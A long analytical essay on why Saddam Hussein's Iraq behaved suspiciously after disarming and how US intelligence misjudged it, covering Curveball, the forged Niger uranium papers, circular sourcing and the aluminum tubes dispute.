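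Saddam's motives probably did change in this way, though nobody can date the change exactly. The Iraq Survey Group found that he hoped to rebuild his WMD, but he could have hoped for that and also been afraid to confess to old crimes. CIA analysts compared the two motives in October 1991 and judged that Iraq cared more about its future options. Braut-Hegghammer thinks this judgment was sensible at the time but faults the analysts for never seriously reconsidering it.

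By the spring of 1995 UNSCOM had strong evidence of a biological program, and Saddam's advisers argued about what to admit. In a meeting recorded that May, Aziz wanted to admit the program. He doubted that this would satisfy the Americans, but he thought that France and Russia could not defend Iraq while its story had such a large gap. Kamil advised against revealing that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. According to Braut-Hegghammer, his reason was that Iraq had concealed its biological weapons among the chemical weapons it declared, so a confession would make inspectors reopen the chemical accounts as well.

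As a result, Iraq admitted in July 1995 to the program but not to the weapons. Braut-Hegghammer describes this partial admission as a bureaucratic compromise. It was hard to believe, because a government has little reason to make large amounts of agent and then leave it in tanks.

Kamil's defection a month later forced Iraq into the fuller confession that he had advised against. Saddam's government ordered officials to give the UN information without restrictions. *Misreading Intentions*, the CIA's January 2006 review of its own mistakes, described Iraq's moves toward openness as "clumsy but genuine", according to excerpts published by Time. Although Iraq had told more of the truth than ever before, its admissions deepened the inspectors' distrust, and its prospects of sanctions relief got worse.

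American policy soon removed most of Iraq's remaining incentive to clear itself. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made the overthrow of Saddam's government official policy. Saddam told his advisers more than once that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In a recorded meeting shortly before the break with UNSCOM, he worried that even his advisers might think he was hiding weapons, and told them, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

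Pauly concludes from this that a threat works only if the target believes the punishment will stop when it complies. Iraq's leaders stopped believing that. Ekeus later said, similarly, that his own inspections could succeed only if the sanctions could credibly end, and that this was politically impossible for American leaders. Iraq's lies were a large part of the reason, because a president who proposed relief would have had to persuade Congress to trust Saddam.

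Fear of the consequences still influenced what Iraqi officials wrote down in 2002. Early that year they considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. In correspondence that Braut-Hegghammer read, they decided against it, arguing that publication would break Iraq's obligations under nonproliferation treaties, expose its former suppliers and reveal operational details of its missiles. Nobody in the correspondence objected that it would reveal an active program.

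The declaration that Iraq gave the UN that December had the same problem. Officials removed some historical information they had previously declared, because someone might read it as evidence of a violation. They also told staff not to use the term "nerve gas" in any communication. Iraq had no nerve gas and the officials wanted to avoid trouble, but to outsiders this looked like an attempt to clean up the evidence, because officials who were hiding a violation would have given much the same order.

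Pauly admits that his own version of the dilemma cannot explain why Saddam let inspectors return in November 2002, when Iraq had less reason than ever to expect a reward. The most likely reason is that the threat of invasion had become much more serious, which suggests that strong pressure could change Iraq's behavior even without a credible promise.

### Orders that officials ignored

Braut-Hegghammer's second main finding is that many of Saddam's officials did not cooperate even when he wanted them to. Foreign governments generally assumed that they would. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The person who gives an order depends on others to carry it out, and they have their own interests and information.

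She found accounts of senior ministers spending hours pleading with their staff to believe that the order to cooperate was real and that disobeying it would mean war. Husam Amin, who ran the Iraqi office that dealt with the inspectors, repeatedly made the same plea in early 2003. Some of his staff cooperated more, some did not, and others hid documents, including centrifuge designs, in their gardens. A few hoped to sell them, and some were waiting for the government to fall.

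Iraqi officials had good reasons to distrust Saddam's order to disclose everything. For years the government had told them to hide things, and an official who handed over the wrong paper might anger Saddam even if a minister had approved its release. Some senior officials also did not believe Saddam when he said that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. If they suspected that he was lying about that, they could reasonably suspect that the order was also for show.

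Saddam was not sure of his subordinates either. In several documents, he and other leaders keep asking for confirmation that Iraq has no active weapons programs. A hostile reader could take these questions as a sign that they wanted such programs. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the leaders were worried about what their scientists might be doing, because when some scientists proposed new biological work in the early 2000s, their superiors refused, saying it would violate UN resolutions.

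This can be true even though *Regime Strategic Intent* found that Saddam "totally dominated" strategic decisions. He could decide alone whether Iraq would have a nuclear program and still be unable to make a frightened engineer dig up a box of drawings. Analysts who overlooked this limit on his power would treat every hidden document as evidence of his current policy.

Disobedience explains individual incidents better than it explains the whole course of events. Iraq's top leaders ordered the worst deceptions, which took place in 1991. Some of the evidence also comes from officials who had a strong motive to remember themselves as urging cooperation, although Braut-Hegghammer could compare their papers with UN sources. Pauly objects that her account puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement. He argues that Western governments contributed as much to the failure, because they did not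 see what Iraq feared before 1995 or recognize its openness afterward.

### Was Saddam bluffing?

The best-known explanation after the war was that Saddam had deliberately left his enemies unsure whether he still had weapons of mass destruction. Iraq was weaker than Iran after 1991, and he faced rebellious Shia and Kurds at home. He had used chemical weapons against both Iran and the rebels, and if they thought he still had some, they might leave him alone. On this account, he wanted the UN to believe he had disarmed, without proving it so thoroughly that Iran would believe it too.

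The main direct evidence is Saddam's conversation with the FBI agent George Piro on June 11, 2004. According to the National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified documents, Saddam named his fear of Iran as one of the main reasons he misled the inspectors and the world about his weapons. The ISG reached a similar conclusion. Duelfer reported that Iraq's leaders believed WMD had twice saved them, which would have made them reluctant to announce that they had none.

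CBS News carried an intelligence insider's version, in which Saddam kept his disarmament secret from Iran but thought the CIA was good enough to discover it. He expected that the United States would then lift the sanctions and Iran would still not know he had disarmed.

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, showed that a policy of ambiguity can make sense. In their model, a big power faces a small one that may have developed WMD. The small power can refuse inspections, and the big power must then decide what to do without knowing whether it has weapons. If the small power has none, this doubt gives it some of the protection that weapons would, so it has less reason to build any, and ambiguity reduces the spread of weapons. But a government acting without information can make serious mistakes, and the doubt does not always protect the small power from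 attack.

Baliga and Sjöström also let the two sides exchange "cheap talk", meaning messages that carry no direct penalty and prove nothing. Such messages can still lead to inspections when the big power needs them most, but only if the "tough" messages, which make inspections more likely, also imply a greater risk that the small power is arming.

A simple example shows the trade-off. The numbers are invented and do not come from the model. A small country's neighbor might attack if the country looks weak, and a big power might attack if the country seems to have dangerous weapons. The country loses 100 from an attack by either and 10 from building weapons.

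| Choice | Cost of weapons | Chance that the neighbor attacks | Chance that the big power attacks | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that it is unarmed | 0 | 30% | 0% | 30 |
| Stay unarmed but leave doubt | 0 | 10% | 5% | 15 |
| Arm openly | 10 | 0% | 15% | 25 |

The country does best by leaving doubt. If it could not do that, it would arm, since a loss of 25 is better than the loss of 30 from proving that it is unarmed. But suppose the big power becomes less tolerant, so that its chance of attacking rises to 25 percent if there is doubt and 40 percent if the country is armed. Leaving doubt now brings a loss of 35 and arming a loss of 50, so the country should prove that it is unarmed. Something like this happened to Iraq after September 2001, but Iraq had already destroyed much of its proof and could no longer fully show that it was unarmed.

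A model with two enemies fits Iraq's position better than one with a single big power. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* analyzes a country with one enemy that would attack if the country were weak and another that would attack if it were growing stronger. Whether ambiguity is a stable choice depends on how aggressive both enemies are and how good their intelligence is. If the story about Saddam's faith in the CIA is true, he was in effect betting that American intelligence was accurate and Iranian intelligence was not.

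A bluff could have been rational, but that does not show that Saddam was bluffing. He consistently denied having weapons, both in public and in private, including to members of his own party in 1995. In the recordings Pauly studied, Saddam and his advisers talk at length about what the inspectors know and whether the sanctions will ever end. Pauly found no new evidence there that they concealed their disarmament to frighten Iran or domestic rebels. In the early 2002 correspondence about publishing the old declarations, security came up only in connection with ballistic missiles and was not a main theme.

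Saddam's statement to the FBI is weaker evidence that he was bluffing to deter Iran than it first appears. He knew that he was talking to an American interrogator, and Duelfer thought that he talked mainly to shape his legacy. He might have preferred to be remembered for outwitting Iran rather than for mishandling the UN. According to the FBI's notes, he was also worried that Iran would discover Iraq's weaknesses, and he said that inspectors would have shown the Iranians where they could do the most damage. He could have wanted to hide those weaknesses without pretending to have nerve gas.

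The idea that Iraq was bluffing also came before the evidence for it. Braut-Hegghammer found that UN inspectors had suggested it to Washington and London as early as 1992, and some of the same people later took part in the postwar investigation. They may have been right both times, but their agreement with their own earlier guess is not independent confirmation.

The surviving evidence supports fear of confession much more strongly than a plan to deceive Iran, though Iran probably mattered as a reason not to advertise weakness. The bluff theory cannot be ruled out entirely. Saddam could have kept such a plan to himself, in which case it would not appear in his officials' letters or perhaps even in his meetings. The captured archive is also incomplete and now largely closed to researchers.

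### Inspectors, bodyguards and spies

Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist who studies biological weapons, argues that in the late 1990s Saddam obstructed the inspectors chiefly to protect the organizations that kept him alive and in power. This explains better than fear of confessing or fear of Iran why Iraq's worst confrontations with UNSCOM came after 1995, when Iraq had largely stopped hiding weapons documents.

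After Kamil's defection revealed how much Iraq had concealed, UNSCOM started to investigate how the concealment worked and who ran it. The investigation led to Saddam's security services, because the people who protected him had also hidden the documents and carried out much of the secret destruction in 1991. Inspectors now asked to enter military sites and palaces, where UNSCOM thought Iraq might be hiding evidence. Saddam thought a visitor to these places could also learn how his guards were organized and where he might be found.

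He had reason to worry. In June 1996, while UNSCOM was demanding access to security sites, Iraqi agents broke up a CIA-backed coup plot. Iraq could also listen to some of the inspectors' supposedly secure telephone calls and get copies of their faxes. By early 1998 at the latest, it knew that UNSCOM was cooperating with Israeli intelligence. In January 1999, American officials told newspapers that the United States had gathered intelligence in Iraq through UNSCOM and used a UN team to place spying devices there.

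Iraq's complaint that some inspectors were spies was partly true, though many outsiders dismissed it as an excuse. This does not mean that UNSCOM was a front for the CIA. The inspectors needed intelligence from other states because Iraq lied to them, and those states expected something in return. The American and British bombing of December 1998 also struck bases of Saddam's guards and intelligence services, so knowledge of these sites was useful for more than disarmament.

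The security services were also keeping secret that Iraq had tested poisons on prisoners. Braut-Hegghammer found that senior officials had discussed wanting to avoid trials like those at Nuremberg. A full account of the biological program would have named the people involved. Inspectors could have learned from it who had destroyed the weapons, but prosecutors might also have used it as evidence against the people it named.

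The CIA accepted much of this explanation in *Misreading Intentions*, acknowledging that its analysts had concentrated on the hunt for WMD and thought too little about what a paranoid dictatorship would most want to protect. One passage quoted by the National Security Archive reads, "Deceptions were perpetrated and detected, but the reasons for those deceptions were misread." The agency had an interest in this conclusion because it placed part of the blame on Iraq's behavior, but the tapes and the history of UNSCOM support it independently.

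Regime security explains the standoffs of 1996 to 1998 better than it explains the lies of 1991. Al-Atheer, for example, was a weapons laboratory, and Iraq could have admitted that without revealing where Saddam slept.

### When inspections endanger the inspected country

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this kind of conflict is a main reason arms control is so rare. Two rivals may both gain from limiting their weapons, because weapons are expensive, but each needs to see enough of the other's activity to be sure the other is not cheating. Inspectors may also learn things that can help an attacker, such as where forces are based, which defenses are weak and how the leadership communicates. If one side needs more access than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach an agreement, even if both would have kept it.

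Iraq after the Gulf War is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. UNSCOM tried to find a level of access that both sides could accept. In June 1996 it agreed that only a small team, accompanied by a senior Iraqi official, would enter sensitive sites. This exposed less of Saddam's security but also reassured the inspectors less, since any delay at the gate gave Iraqis time to remove papers. The disputes continued. Pauly similarly argues that the lists of former weapons sites Iraq had to provide could also have served as target lists for air strikes. He finds more support for this explanation after 1998 than before, because by then the United States openly wanted Saddam gone.

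The argument fits the nuclear program less well, since inspectors could look for enrichment plants without searching a bodyguard's office. But a box of documents or a vial of bacteria could be in any building, including those Saddam most wanted to protect. Giving inspectors access was therefore most dangerous to him where they had the least other evidence.

Fear of invasion also does not account for much of what Iraq concealed before 1995. Admitting to a biological program that no longer existed would not have helped an army invade. Iraq's leaders feared punishment for the admission, and better rules for entering palaces would not have removed that fear.

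By the winter of 2002–03, Iraq was giving inspectors much freer access, even without Iraqi escorts. The trade-off would predict this, since invasion had become a greater danger than exposure. But access could protect Saddam only if the United States was willing to be reassured. In February 2003, Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, urged Iraqi officials to be more forthcoming over dinner in Baghdad. Amin told Blix that the war was going to happen and nothing either of them did would stop it.

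## How weak and false sources filled the gap after 1998

Iraq's conduct gave foreign governments good reason for suspicion, but they lost most of their information from inside the country when the inspectors left in December 1998. Over the next four years, US agencies came to depend on a few exiles and on reports from foreign intelligence services, and several of the most influential reports were false.

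### What the agencies could see

The United States had no embassy in Iraq, so its intelligence officers often had to work from a distance. A senior policymaker told the Robb-Silberman Commission that the agencies were "running on fumes". The commission's *Case Study* reports that after 1998 the CIA had no dedicated source of its own in Iraq reporting on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and that in 2001 it had only a handful of Iraqi sources on any subject.

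The National Security Agency could not intercept the Iraqi communications most likely to contain information about weapons. In 2000 a group studying the problem recommended that the agency look into a particular source of signals, but the agency made no active effort to do so for two years. Satellite photographs were of limited help because they rarely showed what a building was for.

Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), a team of retired senior intelligence officers, reviewed this record for the head of the CIA. In *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, they blamed budget cuts after the Cold War and competition from other targets. Until late 2002, the weapons programs of North Korea and Iran had a higher priority than Iraq's. As a result, analysts relied heavily on information from before late 1998.

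The agencies knew they had little intelligence. In a 1998 assessment, they noted that some human sources described continuing "low-level theoretical research" on nuclear weapons, while others said that all nuclear-related activity had halted. Much of what the agencies received came from foreign services, which protected their informants, so an American analyst might read a report without learning who the source was or how that person knew.

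The reports on chemical weapons were especially poor. Analysts rated none of the reports from human sources about renewed large-scale production as highly reliable, and only six as moderately reliable. One Iraqi chemist claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts recognized this as absurd but still believed his claim that Iraq had learned to stabilize the nerve agent VX. Another source described a castor oil factory that could help make sarin. Castor beans yield ricin, a different poison, so analysts decided that the factory could produce both.

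Another source reported in 2002 on Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile work. Few people in Saddam's secretive government could have known about all four. But each working-level analyst saw only the reports on one subject, so none of them noticed that the same man claimed to know about them all.

### Curveball's mobile factories

The most important source was an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum abroad and is best known by his code name, Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and shared the results with the Defense HUMINT Service, which handled human sources for the Pentagon. The commission did not name him or the foreign service. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense HUMINT Service circulated almost 100 reports from him.

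Curveball said that Iraq had built mobile plants to make biological agents and that one had started production as early as 1997. He claimed to have been present in 1998 when an accident at a plant killed 12 workers. Analysts found the story plausible because a government trying to evade inspectors might well put its factories on trucks. His descriptions were detailed, and American contractors who reproduced his design found that it worked.

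An engineer can describe a workable factory that nobody has built, so someone needed to check Curveball's career, movements and motives to find out whether he had really seen one. The foreign intelligence service would not let Americans question him, saying he refused to speak to them. The Defense HUMINT Service did not try to check him by other means. It told the commission that it was only a "conduit" and that judging his truthfulness was the analysts' job.

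The agencies grew more certain although they still had little evidence besides Curveball. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested that Iraq had made biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production units. In the 2002 Estimate the agencies attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources" and called Curveball "credible". They apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible, but most readers would have thought they were vouching for the man.

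There had been warnings about Curveball from the start. In May 2000 an American official on loan to the CIA was allowed to meet him once, to see whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one, but the results were inconclusive. The official noticed that Curveball had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service handling him had said he spoke none. By early 2001 that service was describing him as "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 a different foreign service, which also received his reports, told the CIA that it believed a significant part of his reporting but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators.

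Physical evidence also counted against him. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route his trucks supposedly took into one site. CIA analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites, and continued to believe him.

### Why the doubts did not reach Powell

In the autumn of 2002 the CIA tried again to get access to Curveball, and the head of the CIA division that dealt with the foreign service had lunch with its representative. By the division chief's account, the representative called Curveball "crazy", said he had had a nervous breakdown, and worried that he was a fabricator. The representative added that his service would deny all this in public to avoid embarrassment. The division chief said he passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had other sources.

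On December 19 an aide to John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, called a meeting to settle how far the CIA should trust Curveball. One of the division's senior officers argued that nobody had vetted him properly, that his story had improved suspiciously over time, and that he had become less helpful once he secured residence rights. A biological weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The aide looked to the analyst as the "master" of the case. In his summary he explained at length the reasons for believing Curveball, and mentioned only later that the foreign service might be "downgrading" its view of him.

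Powell spent several days at CIA headquarters before his UN speech, trying to remove every doubtful claim. On January 27, 2003, CIA officers abroad reported that the foreign service had been unable to verify Curveball's information and urged headquarters to think very seriously before using it. The division chief told the commission that he crossed the material out of a draft of the speech and warned McLaughlin in person. He recalled McLaughlin answering, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." He also said he told Tenet by phone the night before the speech that the reporting had problems.

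McLaughlin did not remember the conversation and said he would never have let the material through if anyone had raised such doubts. Tenet remembered the telephone call but said Curveball did not come up. Two colleagues supported the division chief's account of his warning to McLaughlin, though they knew of it only from him. The commission did not take testimony under oath or rule on who was right. It was confident that McLaughlin had heard some doubts, but less sure how serious they had sounded, because officers tended to soften their criticism in writing or when speaking to superiors. It found no evidence that anyone told Powell about the doubts.

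Part of the failure is clear even though the participants' memories conflict. The division chief knew about Curveball's flaws but, by his own account, did not learn until about a week before Powell's speech that almost the whole biological case rested on him. Some senior managers knew how important Curveball was but denied knowing about the flaws. The CIA's weapons analysts knew about both his importance and his flaws, and believed him anyway. On February 5 Powell presented the mobile plants to the Security Council.

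Curveball's story collapsed once investigators could check it in Iraq. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret program had begun at his workplace. Travel records showed that he had been abroad at the time of the supposed accident. In March 2004 CIA officers finally questioned him, and he could not explain the wall that blocked the route he had described for the mobile labs. The CIA recalled his reports that May. It suspected he had lied to gain permanent asylum and found no sign that anyone had directed him.

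### The fabricator whose report stayed in use

In early 2002 the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam, brought another Iraqi to the Pentagon's attention. He said Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories, which seemed to confirm Curveball's account. CIA officers and a foreign intelligence service soon judged him a fabricator. In May the Defense HUMINT Service issued a notice saying so, but it did not recall his report.

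The notice discrediting the source had no electronic link to his report, so analysts who came across the report saw no warning on it. To reject it, they had to remember the notice and realize that the report came from the same man, which was not always obvious from the text. They began using his information again in July 2002, and it went into the Estimate that October.

Powell used it as well. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings in February 2003 where staff checked the speech. He did not object because he did not know that the passage under discussion came from the same man.

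The commission considered this mistake even less defensible than the reliance on Curveball, because the agencies had already caught the source lying. But it did less damage, and the CIA later concluded that sources connected with the Iraqi National Congress had a "negligible" effect on the overall assessments. That seems fair, since this man supplied one report on mobile plants and Curveball supplied about a hundred, though he also made it look as if another person had confirmed the story.

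### The Niger papers

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger. One included what the service called the verbatim text of an agreement, signed in July 2000, for 500 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate that needs much further processing before anyone can use it in a bomb. The story fitted an earlier report that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican had planned a trip to Niger in 1999.

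Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, and the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador with contacts in Niger. In February 2002, a former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no contract to sell uranium to Iraq and would have known if there had been one. But he also said that an Iraqi delegation had met him in June 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations". He took this to mean uranium and let the matter drop because of the UN sanctions.

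The agencies wrote in the Estimate that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium, but they left the claim out of their key judgments. A few days later, on October 9, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of papers that included the supposed agreement. The State Department passed them to CIA officers, who neither kept copies nor sent any to headquarters. The State Department's intelligence bureau warned other agencies that month that the papers might not be authentic. CIA analysts did not obtain copies until several months later.

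Meanwhile, they kept citing the uranium story. In mid-January 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked what evidence of a nuclear program they had besides aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy. They pointed to attempts to get uranium in Africa and did not mention the doubts. On January 28 Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Saddam "recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa". According to *Case Study*, nobody in the intelligence agencies had asked the White House to remove the line.

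When the United States gave the papers to the IAEA, its experts immediately saw that they were forgeries. The forger had faked signatures, used the wrong titles for officials and cited an outdated law. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then agreed that the papers were false and concluded that the original reports had relied on them. It recalled those reports in early April, after the invasion had begun.

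The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. Jafar Jafar, who had led Iraq's enrichment work, said the ambassador went to Niger to invite its president to Iraq. Investigators also found a 2001 record of an Iraqi embassy turning down a Ugandan businessman's offer of uranium, citing the sanctions.

The forged papers had more influence on the public case for war than on the Estimate. Only the Department of Energy gave the uranium story significant weight in concluding that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Even so, the CIA could have discovered the forgery in October by reading the papers carefully.

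### How repetition passed for corroboration

Anyone who read about "multiple" sources on mobile plants could reasonably assume that several people had independently described the same thing. This is what the agencies actually had:

| Source | Reports on mobile plants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | CIA recalled them in May 2004 |
| Another asylum seeker | 1 | He took it back in October 2003, but nobody recalled the report |
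| Man introduced by the Iraqi National Congress | 1 | Declared a fabricator in May 2002; analysts used the report anyway |
| A source passing on someone else's information | 1 | A foreign service refused to identify the original informant |

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters whether reports are independent. Suppose an analyst thinks a program has a 50 percent chance of existing, and that a report of it is four times as likely to appear if the program exists than if it doesn't. One report raises the probability to 80 percent. Three independent reports raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is more than 98 percent. If all three come from the same person repeating the same story, the probability should stay close to 80 percent.

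Analysts often could not tell which of these situations they were in. Kerr and colleagues found that the CIA's clandestine service too often described the same source differently from one report to the next, so that one person looked like several. Foreign services also shared information without saying where it came from, so two services could hear the same story from the same informant and each treat the other's report as confirmation. The commission thought this was one reason so many Western services agreed about Iraq, which made their agreement weaker evidence than it seemed.

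Belief in one program also strengthened belief in another. A senior CIA analyst recalled that he and other chemical weapons analysts had been "drifting" toward the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical program. Curveball's reports pushed them back the other way, because the analysts reasoned that a government hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

The President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles the president receives each morning, made the problem worse. The commission wrote in *Case Study* that the articles left little room for doubt, and that some had headlines more alarming than their text. Some articles cited multiple sources when nearly all their information came from one. A "daily drumbeat" of articles on the same subject made the evidence seem to be growing even when they all relied on a single source.

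Officials could add to the repetition without meaning to, because the answer to one official's follow-up question often went out as another article that other officials read. The commission saw only a limited selection of these briefs and was not authorized to study how policymakers used them. It could therefore say only that the briefs had probably conveyed too much certainty, not how much they affected decisions.

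### The sources who said the programs had stopped

Several human sources told American intelligence before the war that Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction. CIA officers thought these sources were repeating the Iraqi "party line" and did not consider their information worth circulating. The commission also found that collectors dismissed or did not pursue potential sources with other views.

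The agencies had reason to be cautious about sources who said the weapons were gone, because by the early 1990s they had found that Iraq was feeding false information to American intelligence officers on a large scale. A loyal official, a double agent and an honest informant might all deny that the weapons existed, so the agencies could not tell from a denial alone which kind of source they had. The commission revealed almost nothing about who these sources were or how they knew what they claimed, so it is hard to judge how much weight they deserved.

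One of the sources who denied that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction also said that Iraq would never admit to having none, because that would amount to suicide in the Middle East. This could explain why a disarmed country might still behave suspiciously, although fear of its neighbors was probably not Iraq's main motive. The commission thought he might have come closer to the truth than any other source.

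The agencies did not apply the same caution to sources who said the weapons existed. They kept using a chemist who had told them something absurd, and defended an engineer they could not interview. Iraq might have sent people to lie about disarmament, but exiles who wanted asylum or Saddam's overthrow also had motives to lie. If officers had circulated the denials with a warning about their reliability, analysts could at least have compared them with the other reports.

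Kerr and colleagues wrote that the agencies saw no evidence that the programs had slowed or stopped, which is hard to reconcile with the commission's findings. The two accounts may differ because Kerr and colleagues reviewed the reporting behind the Estimate, which would not have included a denial officers had never circulated.

### Whether better access would have settled the matter

The commission doubted that even a spy close to Saddam could have settled the question. Duelfer estimated that only six or seven senior officials had likely known of the decision to halt the programs. If the CIA had recruited one of them, the commission wrote, "doubts would have lingered". Saddam told his senior commanders in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, but many of them apparently still believed he was keeping some in reserve.

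Reports from senior Iraqis could also be misleading. In September 2002 a foreign service told the CIA that a high official in Baghdad had said Iraq was making and storing chemical weapons. The CIA confirmed that the official had been in contact with the service's source. When CIA officers interviewed the official after the invasion began, he denied having said it. In March 2005 the CIA still did not know which account was true.

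A well-placed informant would still have been valuable. The CIA's nuclear analysts said only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. One such source might not have convinced them, but several sources with separate access could have made the official view much harder to hold.

Checking the existing sources would have been easier than recruiting new ones in Baghdad. The agencies could have pressed harder for a meeting with Curveball, attached a warning to a discredited report or looked up a date. Even without proving that Iraq had disarmed, these checks would have left the agencies roughly where they had been in the late 1990s, when they thought Iraq could have biological weapons but had no reliable evidence of new production.

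Even good collectors would have needed to be asked whether Iraq's weapons programs existed. At about the time of the Estimate, the CIA's weapons center issued a detailed list of the information it wanted about the programs. Kerr and colleagues noted that the list did not include that question and was meant to fill gaps in what the agencies knew about programs they believed were active.

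## How analysts came to read ambiguous evidence as confirmation

The CIA's weapons analysts thought they already knew that Iraq had weapons programs, so they did not ask whether the programs existed. They had badly underestimated Iraq once before.

### The surprise of 1991

In November 1990 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program to build one. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been running a large program and trying several methods of enriching uranium at once. *Case Study* quotes a description of the program as "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization".

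The agencies had made the same mistake about biological weapons. Before the 1991 Gulf War they thought Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 liters of biological agent, but in 1995 Iraq admitted to producing 30,165 liters. They had also underestimated how many missile parts Iraq could make for itself. Each time, analysts had seen little evidence and wrongly concluded that Iraq was doing little.

Analysts still remembered the surprise of 1991 a decade later. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint estimates, later wrote that during 2002 analysts worried that "they may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) says that the failure to detect the September 11 plot had probably strengthened this worry.

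The lesson analysts took from 1991 was partly right. Iraq was good at hiding things, so a lack of evidence meant less than they had once assumed. But Iraq's position had changed since 1990. Bombing had hit nearly all its key nuclear sites, inspectors had spent seven years looking for the rest, and sanctions made it hard to buy replacements. A government that had hidden a large nuclear program before all this might not be able to do it again.

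### The nuclear estimates before 2002

Through the 1990s the agencies applied the lesson fairly carefully. They were sure that Saddam wanted a nuclear weapon, but they treated whether anyone in Iraq was working on one as a separate question. Most of the assessments below came from the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, a panel of nuclear analysts from several agencies.

| Date | What the agencies expected | Whether Iraq had restarted |
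|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Iraq is determined to rebuild its program in secret, probably with gas centrifuges | Not yet |
| October 1997 | Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, with some foreign help | "No firm evidence" |
| 1999 | Without inspectors, Iraq has more opportunity for secret research | No specific evidence |
| December 2000 | Iraq still wants to rebuild | No major steps seen |
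| October 2002 | Iraq will probably have a weapon within the decade, but is unlikely to have one before 2007 to 2009 | Yes, in the view of most agencies |

As early as 1997, six years after the war, the panel could not say whether the period of five to seven years had begun. Its members had seen nothing to suggest that it had, but they did not treat the lack of evidence as a reason to think it hadn't.

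The departure of the inspectors in 1998 was a good reason to worry more, since Iraq could now do things that inspections had prevented. It also allowed a rough test of what analysts believed about Saddam. In 1993 they had predicted that Iraq would speed up its nuclear work if inspections stopped. By December 2000, two years after inspections ended, the agencies had seen no major steps to do so. This was evidence against the prediction, though weak because they could see so little of Iraq. Yet the Senate committee wrote that the belief that Iraq would take advantage of the inspectors' absence became "a hypothesis in search of evidence".

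### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of tubes made of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminum alloy. Authorities abroad seized a shipment, and American analysts obtained samples. The tubes were 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters across, with walls 3.3 millimeters thick.

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a cylinder called a rotor. The heavier atoms move toward the wall, leaving the gas near the center slightly richer in the lighter atoms needed for a bomb. Thousands of machines repeat the process. A rotor has to be light and very strong. A high-strength aluminum tube can serve as a rotor or as the body of a small artillery rocket.

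The CIA decided that the tubes were most likely for centrifuges, and by the time of the 2002 Estimate it considered them "compelling evidence" that Iraq was enriching uranium again or preparing to. The Defense Intelligence Agency agreed. Most of their arguments looked weaker when someone asked what Iraq would have done if it had only wanted rockets.

| Evidence | Why it seemed to point to centrifuges | How it fits rockets |
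|---|---|---|
| The alloy | Strong enough for rotors and supposedly too expensive for rockets | American, Russian and Swiss rockets use it, and Iraq had declared using it in 1996 |
| The price, up to $17.50 a tube | Willingness to pay so much suggested a project of national importance | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |
| Buying through front companies | Iraq was hiding the real user | Iraq also bought harmless goods this way to get around sanctions |
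| Saddam's personal interest | The purchase had high priority | The claim came from one disputed report, and Iraq's leaders had reason to worry about another seizure |
| Very exact specifications | Rockets did not need such precision | Inexperienced engineers often demand too much precision when they copy a design |

The CIA also argued that the tubes resembled older centrifuges, but it combined features of two different machines. The tubes' inner diameter nearly matched a design by the engineer Gernot Zippe, and their length and thick walls were similar to those of the Beams centrifuge, which Iraq had worked on before the Gulf War. Beams had never got his design to work beyond a pilot plant. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the senators found that the CIA was wrong to say that the tubes matched a published design from the 1950s.

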